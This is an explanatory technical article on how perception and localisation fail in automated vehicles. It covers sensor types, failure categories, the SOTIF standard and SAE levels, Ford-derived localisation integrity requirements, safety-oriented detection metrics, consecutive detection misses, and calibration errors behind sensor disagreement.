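# Perception and localisation failures in automated driving: sensor disagreement, difficult conditions and learning from recorded events

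## What perception and localisation do, and how they fail

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Perception is the software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, listing objects, free space, signals and road features. Localisation estimates the vehicle's position and heading, usually relative to a stored map. Every later decision, from a lane change to an emergency stop, depends on both.

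Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other companies sell cars that steer and brake while a person watches the road. Perception and localisation can fail in either kind of vehicle, but different people have to deal with it.

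### One moment of driving

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a delivery van stopped at the kerb.

The outward-facing sensors are cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. Their images can capture the text on a street sign or the colour of a traffic light, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. An echo from a van 20 m ahead returns after about 130 billionths of a second, and many such echoes form a cloud of 3D points. Radar times radio waves in a similar way, and the change in the echo's frequency also gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding. Waymo uses lidar to measure the geometry of the scene, cameras to interpret what is in it, and radar to measure speed and to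 keep sensing in rain, fog or dust that can obscure a camera's view.

The remaining sensors measure the car's own position and motion. A GNSS receiver computes position from the arrival times of signals from satellite systems such as GPS and Galileo. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rate of turn. Wheel sensors count rotations, which gives speed and distance as long as the tyres grip.

Detection software searches data from the outward-facing sensors for relevant objects and gives each one a class, a position and a size. At first it may find only a head above the van's bonnet. Tracking links detections over time into one pedestrian with a speed and a direction, and keeps the pedestrian on the list for a while if the van hides them again. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more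 similar than people think*, Waymo's software matches lidar measurements to the corresponding camera pixels and can then place each object precisely in three dimensions. The matching depends on calibration, in which engineers measure where each sensor sits and which way it points. Some systems fuse the raw data before looking for objects, while others find objects in each sensor's data and then merge the lists.

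Localisation runs alongside perception. The software updates its estimate of the car's position from moment to moment with inertial and wheel data, and uses GNSS to place that estimate in global coordinates. It then refines the estimate by map matching, which compares the kerbs, lane markings or building fronts around the car with a stored map and searches for the position at which the two line up. With a good position, the software can look up things that the sensors may not show, for example that the van is standing in a parking bay rather than a traffic lane, or that there is a crossing just beyond it. Waymo treats the map as one more input next to the sensors, and finds it most helpful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Using the map also leaves computing power free for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

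Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, meaning a path and a speed, that keeps clear of those places and follows the traffic rules. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The whole chain repeats many times a second.

### The ways it goes wrong

The table defines the failures that matter for the rest of the subject. Its road examples are illustrations, not recorded incidents.

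| Failure | What happens | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | | |
| Missed object | A real object never enters the list | The list has no pedestrian beside the van, and the car keeps its speed |
| Invented object | The list contains something that does not exist | A radar echo from a metal bridge becomes a stationary car, and the vehicle brakes hard in moving traffic |
| Misplaced object | The object is real but its position is wrong | A cyclist appears half a metre closer to the kerb than they are, and the car passes too near |
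| Misclassified object | The object is real but its class is wrong | A person pushing a bicycle counts as a cyclist, so the predicted path is wrong |
| Late object | The information is right but out of date | The car in front enters the list as "braking" half a second after its driver brakes |
| Dropped object | A tracked object disappears from the list while still present | A motorcycle passes behind a lorry, its track ends, and the car starts to change lane |
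| **Localisation** | | |
| Sudden jump | The position estimate shifts in an instant | At the end of an underpass the estimate moves one lane to the left, and the car steers to correct an error that it does not have |
| Slow drift | The error grows a little at a time | In a long tunnel the estimate slides sideways, and the car slides with it towards the lane edge |
| Wrong heading | The position is right but the direction is off | An error of one degree displaces the mapped lane by 0.9 m at a distance of 50 m |
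| Overconfident estimate | The true error is much larger than the stated uncertainty | The software reports an accuracy of 10 cm while the car is a metre off, so nothing prompts it to slow down |

Localisation errors can look like perception errors in a log. If the vehicle's estimate of its heading is wrong, a parked car that lidar has measured correctly can still appear in the wrong lane of the map.

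Some causes of localisation error are easy to underrate because they would not make a person feel lost. Gadd, in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, gives the example of a straight road with few junctions. A radar detects two lines of strong echoes that look much the same along the whole road, so the car may be able to determine its position across the road but not along it. Vegetation that fills a camera's view causes similar trouble, as does traffic that hides the kerb from a lidar that needs it to find the car's lane. Sensors also introduce errors, such as lens flare in a camera or radar waves that reach the receiver after reflecting off a second surface.

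Gadd and co-workers found that it helps if the software rejects any motion estimate in which the car moves sideways. Cars do not move that way, so the estimate must come from a bad match. This ought to work better against jumps than against drift, because each small step of a drift is a movement a real car could make.

### Why later stages cannot put it right

A planner works from the list of objects that perception produces, so it cannot brake for an object that is missing from the list. It also cannot recover the time lost when an object is detected late. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 m every second, so a half-second delay in perception means it travels 6.9 m before anything downstream can react. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead and the car brakes firmly, at 7 m/s². The car needs 13.8 m to stop, so if it reacts immediately, it stops about 4 m short of the pedestrian. If the pedestrian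 is added to the list half a second late, the car is still travelling at about 22 km/h when it reaches them.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) studied perception failures by corrupting the data passed from perception to control. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street through a stream of five vehicles that had the right of way. The study injected failures in 9,661 runs and none in another 8,695.

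| Injected failure | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| Invented vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay of about 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.8 times |
| All distances scaled by one random factor | 1.5 times (inconclusive: 95% interval 0.7 to 2.7) |

Collisions were rare to begin with, at odds of about 0.01, so the top row means a rise from roughly one crossing in a hundred to five or more. These figures come from one simulated junction with a deliberately simple controller and should not be applied to real streets. They probably also understate the effect of a failure when one occurs. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether to inject the failure, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. About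 four in five of those runs would therefore have contained no failure, yet they count in the averages.

The order of the rows is more informative than the numbers, though it depends on the size of each fault (a two-second delay would surely have done worse than a half-second one). It makes sense that missing vehicles rank first, because the car may move into a gap that is occupied. When it detects a vehicle that isn't there, it often just waits, even though the gap is open.

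Later stages can leave some margin for perception errors. A planner can slow down beside every parked van in case somebody is behind it. Waymo also runs a separate layer on the car that tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. But a check that relies on the same object list as the planner will lack the same objects, so how well such a layer protects against a missed pedestrian depends on how much of its information comes from other sources.

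### A broken part or a limit of the design

An automated car can miss a pedestrian because of a fault, such as a loose lidar connector that cuts out when it gets hot. It can also miss one because of a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of the design that causes unsafe behaviour even when every component works to specification. For example, the detector may fail because its training data contained few people standing partly behind vans.

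The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. For perception, that assumption is doubtful. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, covers functions that may be unsafe even without a fault. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These can lie in the specification (it omits the requirement to obey a police officer's hand signals) or in performance (the detector's range shrinks at dusk). A condition that exposes an insufficiency, such as low sun on a wet road, is called a triggering condition. Even the optical quality of the windscreen in front of a camera or the content of a map can matter under the standard.

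It is useful to distinguish these problems from faults, even though ISO acknowledges that they could all be classed as systematic faults, because the two are not equally easy to detect. If a lidar fails and stops sending data, the car's self-diagnosis can raise an alarm, but a detector can miss a pedestrian and report an empty road while every component passes its tests. Preventing such a miss requires a better design, better data, or a narrower set of conditions in which the system may drive, rather than replacement parts.

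### Who has to notice

That set of conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD). It covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the developer intends the system to drive itself. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer had to describe under the draft of the first global UN rules for automated driving, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users that the system will meet. A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human and require its maker to keep monitoring it on the road.

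A car relies on perception and localisation to stay inside its ODD. It needs to determine its position to stay within a geographic limit, and it needs its sensors to detect fog. If either fails, the car can leave its ODD without detecting that it has done so.

Authorities can also limit where a system drives, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Recall labels like these describe the situation without showing which stage of the system failed. A car can mishandle a closed lane because perception missed the cones, because its map was out of date, or because it planned badly despite perfect information.

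Who must catch a failure depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels according to the role that the design gives to the person and to the system:

- Level 0: the person drives.
- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the system handles both, and the driver watches the road throughout.
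- Level 3: the system does all the driving within its ODD, but a person must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving within its ODD and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to safety without help.
- Level 5: as Level 4, with no limit to the ODD.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the driver has to brake. SAE International defines the driver's role by the system's design, not by what the person does, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver. At Level 3, the person takes over on request, but an object that perception has missed does not trigger a request. Driverless operation starts at Level 4, the level at which Waymo's taxis work. Nobody on board has a duty to notice anything, so the system must either detect its own failures or stay safe despite them. The safety of the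 intended functionality (SOTIF) standard applies from Level 1 upwards; ISO now lists the 2022 edition for revision.

### When one network does the whole job

A pure end-to-end system replaces the separate stages described so far with a single neural network, which takes in sensor data, outputs a trajectory or steering commands, and is trained as a whole. Wayve, a British company, trains one model for the entire driving task, and Tesla scrapped its older modular code in favour of an end-to-end design. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Mercedes-Benz had signed a deal to put Wayve's software into production models within two years.

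However, the label "end-to-end" covers more than one design. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted by Understanding AI, points out that it describes a way of training, not an architecture. A network can consist of modules and still be trained by passing error signals back through all of them. Waymo builds its own system this way. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one module fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects and learned numerical summaries. Alongside it, a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are otherwise clear. A decoder takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Engineers can still inspect the list of objects to check whether it includes a particular pedestrian.

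A network that maps pixels directly to a trajectory may not produce a list of detected objects. The car can still behave as if a pedestrian were absent, but an investigator who has only the bad trajectory must work out whether the network missed the pedestrian or misjudged the danger. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the modular approach was much easier to debug. Tesla abandoned it because engineers found it hard to write human values into code.

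Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the largest AI models still hallucinate and that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems creates safety risks (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)). Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. Understanding AI suspects that both camps exaggerate how much their systems differ, and notes that Wayve's own diagram of its model includes a "safety expert sub-system" that sounds a little like Waymo's fusion module.

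Some designs use both approaches. The chipmaker NVIDIA runs a conventional software stack and a reasoning model side by side, and an arbitration layer chooses between their proposed trajectories in real time, according to a sponsored conference report in Japanese, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026). Anyone investigating a failure in such a car must first find out which trajectory it was following.

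## How accurate position and detection must be

Engineers setting a localisation requirement can start from the known widths of lanes and cars. They have no such starting point for perception, where requirements are much less settled.

*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) derives how often a car may be wrong about its position, and by how much. Later work on position often refers to this derivation, which came from Ford.

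### From fatal crashes to a failure rate

In 2016 US roads saw 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles. Commercial aviation averaged 0.025 per 100 million miles between 2010 and 2015, and Reid and colleagues took that as their goal. They describe it as a hundredfold improvement, although the two figures are closer to fifty times apart. Since the average fatal crash killed 1.09 people, the goal comes to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. The rest is a division of that budget:

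1. Assume that one failure in 100 ends in a fatal crash. The car may then fail 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per mile.
2. Split this equally, with 10⁻⁸ for the driving system and 10⁻⁸ for the rest of the vehicle, such as its brakes and tyres.
3. Give localisation a tenth of the driving system's share, 10⁻⁹ per mile, because its errors pass on into planning and control.
4. Convert to hours. At speeds from 10 to 85 mph, 10⁻⁹ per mile is between 10⁻⁸ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Reid and colleagues use 10⁻⁸, the strict end of the range.

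That allows one localisation failure in 100 million hours of driving.

### From lane width to an alert limit

The alert limit is the largest position error at which driving is still considered safe. Reid and colleagues chose it so that a car whose error is within the limit is always inside its lane. They based it on the largest passenger vehicle that US road design allows for, which is 2.1 m wide and 5.8 m long.

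| Sideways room on each side | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 3.0 m |
| Straight road | 0.75 m | 0.45 m |
| After allowing for a curve (radius 150 m; 20 m) | 0.72 m | 0.33 m |
| After allowing for heading error (1.50°; 0.50°) | **0.57 m** | **0.29 m** |

The curve matters because a long box does not fit neatly into a bent lane. If the lane has width w and radius r, a box of length y fits only if its width is at most

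x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) + w/2 − r.

On the freeway, Reid and colleagues allow an error of 1.5 m forwards or backwards, so the box is 5.8 + 3.0 = 8.8 m long. The formula gives a width of 3.54 m. Subtracting the car's width and halving the remainder leaves 0.72 m on each side.

Heading error takes up more room, because it also shifts the estimated positions of the car's corners. At 1.5°, this uses about 0.15 m. Local streets have much less room to spare, so the heading limit there is only 0.50°. The limit on forward error also shrinks to 0.29 m, because a forward error becomes a sideways one in a right-angled turn.

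A mid-size car has more room, with limits of 0.72 m on freeways and 0.44 m on local streets. A 2.6 m wide lorry has only 0.50 m on each side in a straight freeway lane, before any deductions. The pass-or-fail limits used for lorries are covered under "How a vehicle loses its position".

### Protection level, integrity and availability

A car on the road cannot measure its true position error, so it computes a protection level, which is a continuously updated bound on the error at a stated probability. The car may drive itself while the protection level is below the alert limit.

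The Stanford diagram separates the possible outcomes by plotting the protection level against the true error. These examples use the freeway limit of 0.57 m.

| Outcome | Protection level | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal operation | 0.40 m | 0.15 m | The car drives on, correctly |
| Misleading information | 0.40 m | 0.50 m | The bound is wrong, but the car is still in its lane |
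| Hazardously misleading information | 0.40 m | 0.80 m | The car may cross the lane line, with no warning |
| System unavailable | 0.90 m | 0.15 m | The car must slow down, stop or hand over, although its position is good |

Integrity measures how far the protection level can be trusted, expressed as the probability that the true error exceeds it undetected. The limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour applies to the hazardous outcome in the third row. Availability is the share of time that the protection level stays below the alert limit. The outcomes in the first three rows look identical from inside the car, and distinguishing them afterwards requires a separate, more accurate measurement of position.

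A car with a very cautious protection level will rarely underestimate its position error, but it will also rarely be allowed to drive, so its availability will be low. *Fault-Free Integrity of Urban Driverless Vehicle Navigation with Multi-Sensor Integration* (2024) simulated a 9 km drive through Chicago, starting every 15 minutes for a day. With high-precision satellite positioning alone, availability never reached 100% beyond the first 2 km. Full availability over the whole route required inertial and wheel sensors plus a lidar fix on a mapped landmark every 15 to 35 m, even assuming that no sensor had a fault.

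A computed bound on position error needs testing before it can be called a protection level. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on positioning in road tunnels, calls its bound a "candidate" until tests show how often errors stay within it, how often the system wrongly classifies the car as safe, and how quickly the system raises an alert.

### From one in 100 million to 95 per cent

Engineers cannot check a one-in-100-million figure in a few weeks of test driving, so they usually quote 95% accuracy, the error that the system stays within 95% of the time. Reid and colleagues convert between the two figures by assuming that errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. On that curve, 95% of errors lie within 1.96 standard deviations, and all but one in 100 million lie within 5.73. The ratio is 2.92, so an alert limit of 0.57 m becomes a 95% accuracy of 0.20 m, and 0.29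 m becomes 0.10 m.

The argument does not hold in reverse, because a car can have a 95% error of 0.20 m and still exceed the alert limit too often. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 m for 99.9% of the time and 0.50 m for the remaining 0.1%, perhaps beside tall buildings. The 95% error is still 0.20 m, but the error exceeds 0.57 m about 2.5 times in 10,000, which is 25,000 times as often as the target allows.

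Reid and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not be Gaussian. The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that safety depends on the tail of the error distribution, but it still gives the Ford figures as the requirement for automated vehicles.

Aviation handles this with an overbound, a deliberately wide bell curve that covers the real tail. Kigotho and Rife point out in *Comparison of Rectangular and Elliptical Alert Limits for Lane-Keeping Applications* that the overbound should be no wider than necessary, because any excess width reduces availability. In the example above, one fixed bound covering all but one error in 100 million would have to be about 2.2 m, almost four times the alert limit, so the car could never drive. The car needs a protection level that rises in the bad 0.1% and falls again afterwards, so it has to detect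 when that 0.1% occurs.

The conversion also treats a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour as a share of individual position estimates, which is what the 5.73 standard deviations describe. If an error typically lasts ten seconds before a new one replaces it, an hour contains 360 chances to fail, and a probability of 10⁻⁸ for each gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Meeting the hourly target would then require accuracy of about 0.17 m at 95% rather than 0.20 m. The Chicago study acknowledges that a requirement should cover a period or a distance, but applies its own limits moment by moment to keep the calculation manageable.

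### How well the other premises hold

The aviation target is a choice. No regulator had set official numerical requirements for self-driving cars when the Chicago study appeared in 2024, and the UN's benchmark of a competent human driver is much less demanding than an airliner's safety record. The assumed ratio of one fatal crash in 100 is also a choice. It is cautious, because US data show one fatal crash per 172 reported crashes and many minor crashes go unreported. But those data cover human drivers, and nobody knows whether crashes would be as mild when a car places itself one lane too far left with high confidence. Reid and colleagues claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy.

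These choices barely affect the accuracy figure if errors follow a bell curve. Loosening the target about fifty times, to near today's human record, changes the freeway requirement from 0.20 m to 0.22 m. Using aviation's ratio of one fatal accident in ten changes it to 0.18 m. The requirement depends almost entirely on the widths of the lane and the car.

The choices matter far more for proving that a system meets the requirement. Even if localisation had never failed in Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, that record would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, which is fifteen times the Ford allowance.

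The equal split with the rest of the vehicle looks optimistic. Reid and colleagues estimate that vehicle faults cause 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile today, and they take this as a sign that 10⁻⁸ is achievable. But at their ratio of one fatal crash per 100 crashes, those faults alone would cause 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, nearly double the target for the entire car.

Kigotho and Rife also found that the derivation makes no allowance for steering error. A car that knows its position exactly can still run 0.2 m off its intended path, and this error must be subtracted from the same margin. That would leave 0.37 m on the freeway and 0.09 m on a local street, where the remainder is hardly a usable limit.

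They also found that the limit on forward error can be relaxed by using an ellipse instead of a rectangle. A rectangular limit allows for the worst sideways and forward errors occurring together, which is unlikely, and an ellipse excludes that case. On a 3 m wide lane with a 20 m radius, and with the sideways limit held at 0.30 m, the ellipse raises the permitted error along the road from 0.68 m to 1.65 m for the largest passenger vehicle. This suits lidar and cameras, which generally fix a car's position across the road better than along it.

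In *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles*, Kusari and Saha (2023) object more broadly that the Ford framework is too restrictive. They say it counts every departure from the lane as a failure, treats a line next to an empty hard shoulder the same as a line next to traffic, and does not account for how the situation changes over time. They propose a penalty that starts at the lane line and rises smoothly, depending on the type of road, the speed and the gap in the next lane.

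The point about shoulders is a good one. The complaint that cars often leave their lane on purpose, for instance to pass an obstacle, is weaker, because a car that swerves deliberately must still locate itself. The replacement is not ready for use. Kusari and Saha chose its parameters by hand and did not test it on driving data. As written, its curvature term also gives a lower penalty on sharper bends, where the geometry leaves less room.

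The Ford limits apply to position relative to the map, but the map can also be wrong. To account for this, *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) divides the allowed error equally between localisation and the map. Because the squares of independent errors add, each share is the total divided by √2. The localisation limit is then 0.41 m on freeways and 0.21 m on local streets.

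The paper covers driver assistance and assumes that the driver fails to catch 40% of the system's failures. On that basis it allows 10⁻⁶ localisation failures per hour, a hundred times the rate for a driverless car. The accuracy required at 95% is still stricter than in 2019, at 0.16 m on freeways and 0.08 m on local streets. At the driverless rate, it would be 0.14 m and 0.07 m.

Dividing by √2 allows too much map error. The formula is meant for errors that vary from trip to trip, but a kerb misplaced on the map is in the same wrong place for every car that passes.

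### What an average detection score measures

If a car steers by painted lines, the error in the detected lane centre must not exceed the space on each side of the car when it is centred in the lane. *LSM* (2024), a safety metric for lane detection, treats an error of more than 80% of that space as putting the vehicle too close to the edge. For a vehicle of the maximum permitted width, 2.55 m, in a 3.6 m lane, that 80% limit is 0.42 m.

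Accuracy requirements are harder to set for object detection than for position. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) found in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that safety standards mostly leave manufacturers to decide how to test perception. This is partly because nobody can write a complete definition of a pedestrian, so developers define it through training examples instead.

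One proposal that Hoss and colleagues cite allows about 10⁻⁹ safety-critical failures per hour, and another requires 10⁷ hours between perception failures that could lead to unsafe behaviour. Both depend on deciding which errors count as such failures, and the usual scores do not help with that.

The most common score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). To calculate it, engineers run a detector on recorded scenes in which people have marked every object. A detection is correct if it is close enough to a marked object of the same class, for example with their centres within 2 m of each other. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a scene contains 100 cars and the detector reports 90, 80 of them correctly, precision is 89% and recall is 80%.

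Detectors also give each detection a confidence score. Accepting detections with lower scores raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all object classes.

This calculation does not depend on where the car is going. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parked car 50 m away in the next lane and a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course. Missing either one lowers recall by the same amount. A detector could therefore improve its score by finding more of the distant parked cars while getting slightly worse at detecting objects directly ahead. The score also excludes some errors, such as misread traffic lights, which come up in a field test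 described under "Tracing a recorded event to its cause".

### Scores that weigh errors by danger

Placing a lorry a metre too far away is more dangerous than placing it a metre too near, because the car brakes late instead of early. Standard scores treat the two errors alike. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that checks whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether the box's near side is no further away than the object's. It combines this with an existing benchmark score that also penalises missed objects and false detections.

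In their earlier simulations, the combined score correlated at 0.925 with how often the simulated car crashed, compared with 0.699 for mAP. Squaring these correlations shows that the combined score accounts for roughly 86% of the variation in crash rates and mAP for roughly 49%. The ranking of detectors also changes, because two that do well on conventional measures do less well on the safety-oriented one.

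Liao and colleagues retrained an end-to-end driving model so that errors on the near side of an object counted for more. Its collision rate on recorded scenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A team choosing between the two versions by the standard score would have picked the one with the higher collision rate.

Kaul and colleagues instead convert each error into physical effort. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking that avoiding it would have required. With a stationary object at distance R, a speed v and a reaction time t, this is

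a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 s, stopping for a stationary car 50 m ahead requires gentle braking of 2.1 m/s². At 20 m, it requires 6.1 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. When a detector reports an object that isn't there, the error can be measured by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. One detector produced fewer phantom cars than another (36,239 against 40,172) but would have caused 50% more unnecessary braking because its phantoms lasted longer.

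Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for concern. The remaining errors can't all be counted as near-crashes, because the filter ignores lanes. On one data set, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding failures worth examining, not for certifying a car.

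Another approach is to measure how detection errors affect planning. Hoss and colleagues describe a metric that gives a planner first the true list of objects and then the detected one, and measures how much its preferred trajectory changes. This is the most direct measure of what matters, and it would considerably reorder the rankings of a public detection contest. However, the score depends on the planner, so the same detector can score differently with a different planner.

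*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises undetected objects within collision range and accounts for how long detection takes. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because an error about the lane can change which objects are dangerous. Both papers state that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

### Misses in a row

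Missing an object in a single frame seldom matters, because tracking estimates a known object's position during a short gap. Consecutive misses are more dangerous. At ten frames per second, five in a row last half a second, which is enough to turn the safe stop in the earlier pedestrian example into a collision.

Suppose a detector misses an object in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the object in five given consecutive frames is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If each miss is instead followed by another with probability 0.9, that probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.7%. This is more than 65 million times higher, even though the overall miss rate, and therefore the recall, is unchanged.

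For an object that stays in view, the independent detector would miss five or more frames in a row about once in 32 years of continuous driving. The other would do so about 24 times an hour, and its average run of misses would last ten frames, or one second.

Real detectors resemble the second case. The cause of a miss, such as a bad angle, an unusual shape or a van in the way, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Kaul and colleagues found a vehicle almost directly ahead that a detector combining lidar and camera data missed for about 16 seconds. In another scene, the same detector missed a car in its own lane for 38 frames in a row. It found about 60% of cars in that data set, so if its misses were independent, the probability of missing a car 38 times in a row would be below 10⁻¹⁵.

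The share of frames missed is almost useless as a safety requirement. It would be better to limit how often an object in the car's path is missing from the system's list of detected objects for longer than the braking distance allows, and to measure those gaps directly in recorded driving instead of multiplying per-frame miss rates together.

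## Why sensors disagree

A car carries several kinds of sensor partly so that when one misses something for a long time, its output will conflict with another's. Sensor disagreement means that two sensors, or a sensor and the map, support incompatible descriptions of the same scene at the same moment. (Conflicts with the map are covered in "How a vehicle loses its position".) A disagreement shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. If a camera and a lidar place the same cyclist in positions a metre apart, a bracket may have bent, a clock may be running late, or a network may have misjudged the distance, and each fault needs a different repair.

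| Cause | Pattern in the data | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The same angular offset on every object, even when nothing is moving | Park among fixed objects and measure the offset at several distances |
| Time | An offset that grows with speed and vanishes at a standstill | Plot the offset against speed, and compare the raw timestamps |
| Physics | One object or surface is absent from one sensor's raw data, while its surroundings line up | Look for laser returns, radar echoes or pixels where the object should be |
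| Interpretation | Both sensors recorded the object, but the detections differ | Run the same raw data through another network |
| Association | Each sensor's own list is right, but the merged list has an object too many or too few | Repeat the matching offline from the separate lists |

Geometry and timing errors are worth ruling out first because they can also produce the other symptoms. For example, if lidar data is late, the software can count one car as two.

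### Geometry

If a sensor's calibration is off by 0.5° in direction, an object 60 m away appears 0.5 m to one side (60 × tan 0.5°). At 100 m, a 1° error shifts the object by 1.7 m, about half a lane. Li, Gou and colleagues (2025) warn of the same effect on distant objects in *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets*, and describe an automatic calibration procedure for factories and after-sales service.

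If a camera sits 2 cm from where the software assumes, every object is 2 cm out of place, which is about ten pixels for a post beside the car and less than one for a distant lorry. If the camera points in a different direction from the one assumed, near and far objects shift by about the same number of pixels. Direction errors also seem to be more dangerous. In the simulated crossing by Nascimento and colleagues, scaling distances narrowed the gap to the nearest vehicle but, unlike rotating positions, did not clearly lead to more collisions.

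Most measurements of the effect on detection come from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, a 32-beam lidar and five radars. Its detection score, NDS, combines mean average precision (mAP) with errors in the position, size, heading and speed of detected objects. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested BEVFusion, a well-established network that merges camera and lidar data on a grid viewed from above.

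| Input to BEVFusion | NDS (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Both sensors, no fault | 70.3 |
| Misaligned in space: mild, medium, severe | 58.4, 49.4, 42.4 |
| Misaligned in time: mild, medium, severe | 62.8, 53.9, 46.8 |
| Lidar alone | 53.6 |

With medium or severe spatial misalignment, the network performed worse with two sensors than with the lidar alone. It combines the data from both sensors at each grid position, so a misaligned sensor adds data about the wrong place.

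Other designs lose less accuracy when the sensors are miscalibrated. *FastBEVFusion* (Sanitz, Gülsoylu and colleagues, 2026) lets each lidar feature draw on camera features over a range of depths instead of a single point. Random errors in the camera calibration lowered its detector's mAP only from 63.4 to 61.8. Part of that tolerance came from training on such errors, and a version without this training fell from 62.0 to 58.2. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) repaired some of the damage after fusion, raising mAP under miscalibration from 48.0 to 52.9. However, tolerance makes faults such as a bent bracket harder to diagnose, because the car shows fewer signs of them.

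Camera-only detectors also depend on accurate camera positions and angles, because they combine several views. In *NCGR*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated cameras by up to 15° about each axis and moved them by up to 10 cm along it. One established detector's nuScenes detection score (NDS) fell from 51.8 to 46.2 with one of the six cameras disturbed, and to 28.0 with five. Their correction raised the five-camera score to 39.7. These stress tests used errors far larger than gradual drift would normally cause.

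### Finding out which sensor has moved

Comparing a lidar with a camera shows how far they are misaligned with each other, but not which one has moved. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) describes one test with the lidar rotated and another with the camera rotated by the same angle in the opposite direction. The mismatch between the sensors was identical in both tests, but four fusion detectors lost far more accuracy when the lidar had moved, because they take an object's position mainly from the lidar. Many automatic methods always adjust the lidar to match the camera. If the camera has moved, this adjustment transfers its error to the lidar data and makes a mild problem serious.

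Tahiraj and colleagues' alternative needs no second sensor. When a car drives straight ahead, fixed objects should appear to move straight backwards in its lidar data. If the lidar points 2° to one side, the objects also appear to slide sideways, by 0.35 m for every 10 m travelled. Tahiraj and colleagues trained a network to recognise such patterns.

| Error in the lidar's direction | Share of samples flagged as misaligned |
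|---|---|
| 0.4° or less (counts as aligned) | 26% |
| 0.5 to 1° | 80% |
| 1 to 2° | 80% |
| 2 to 5° | 90% |

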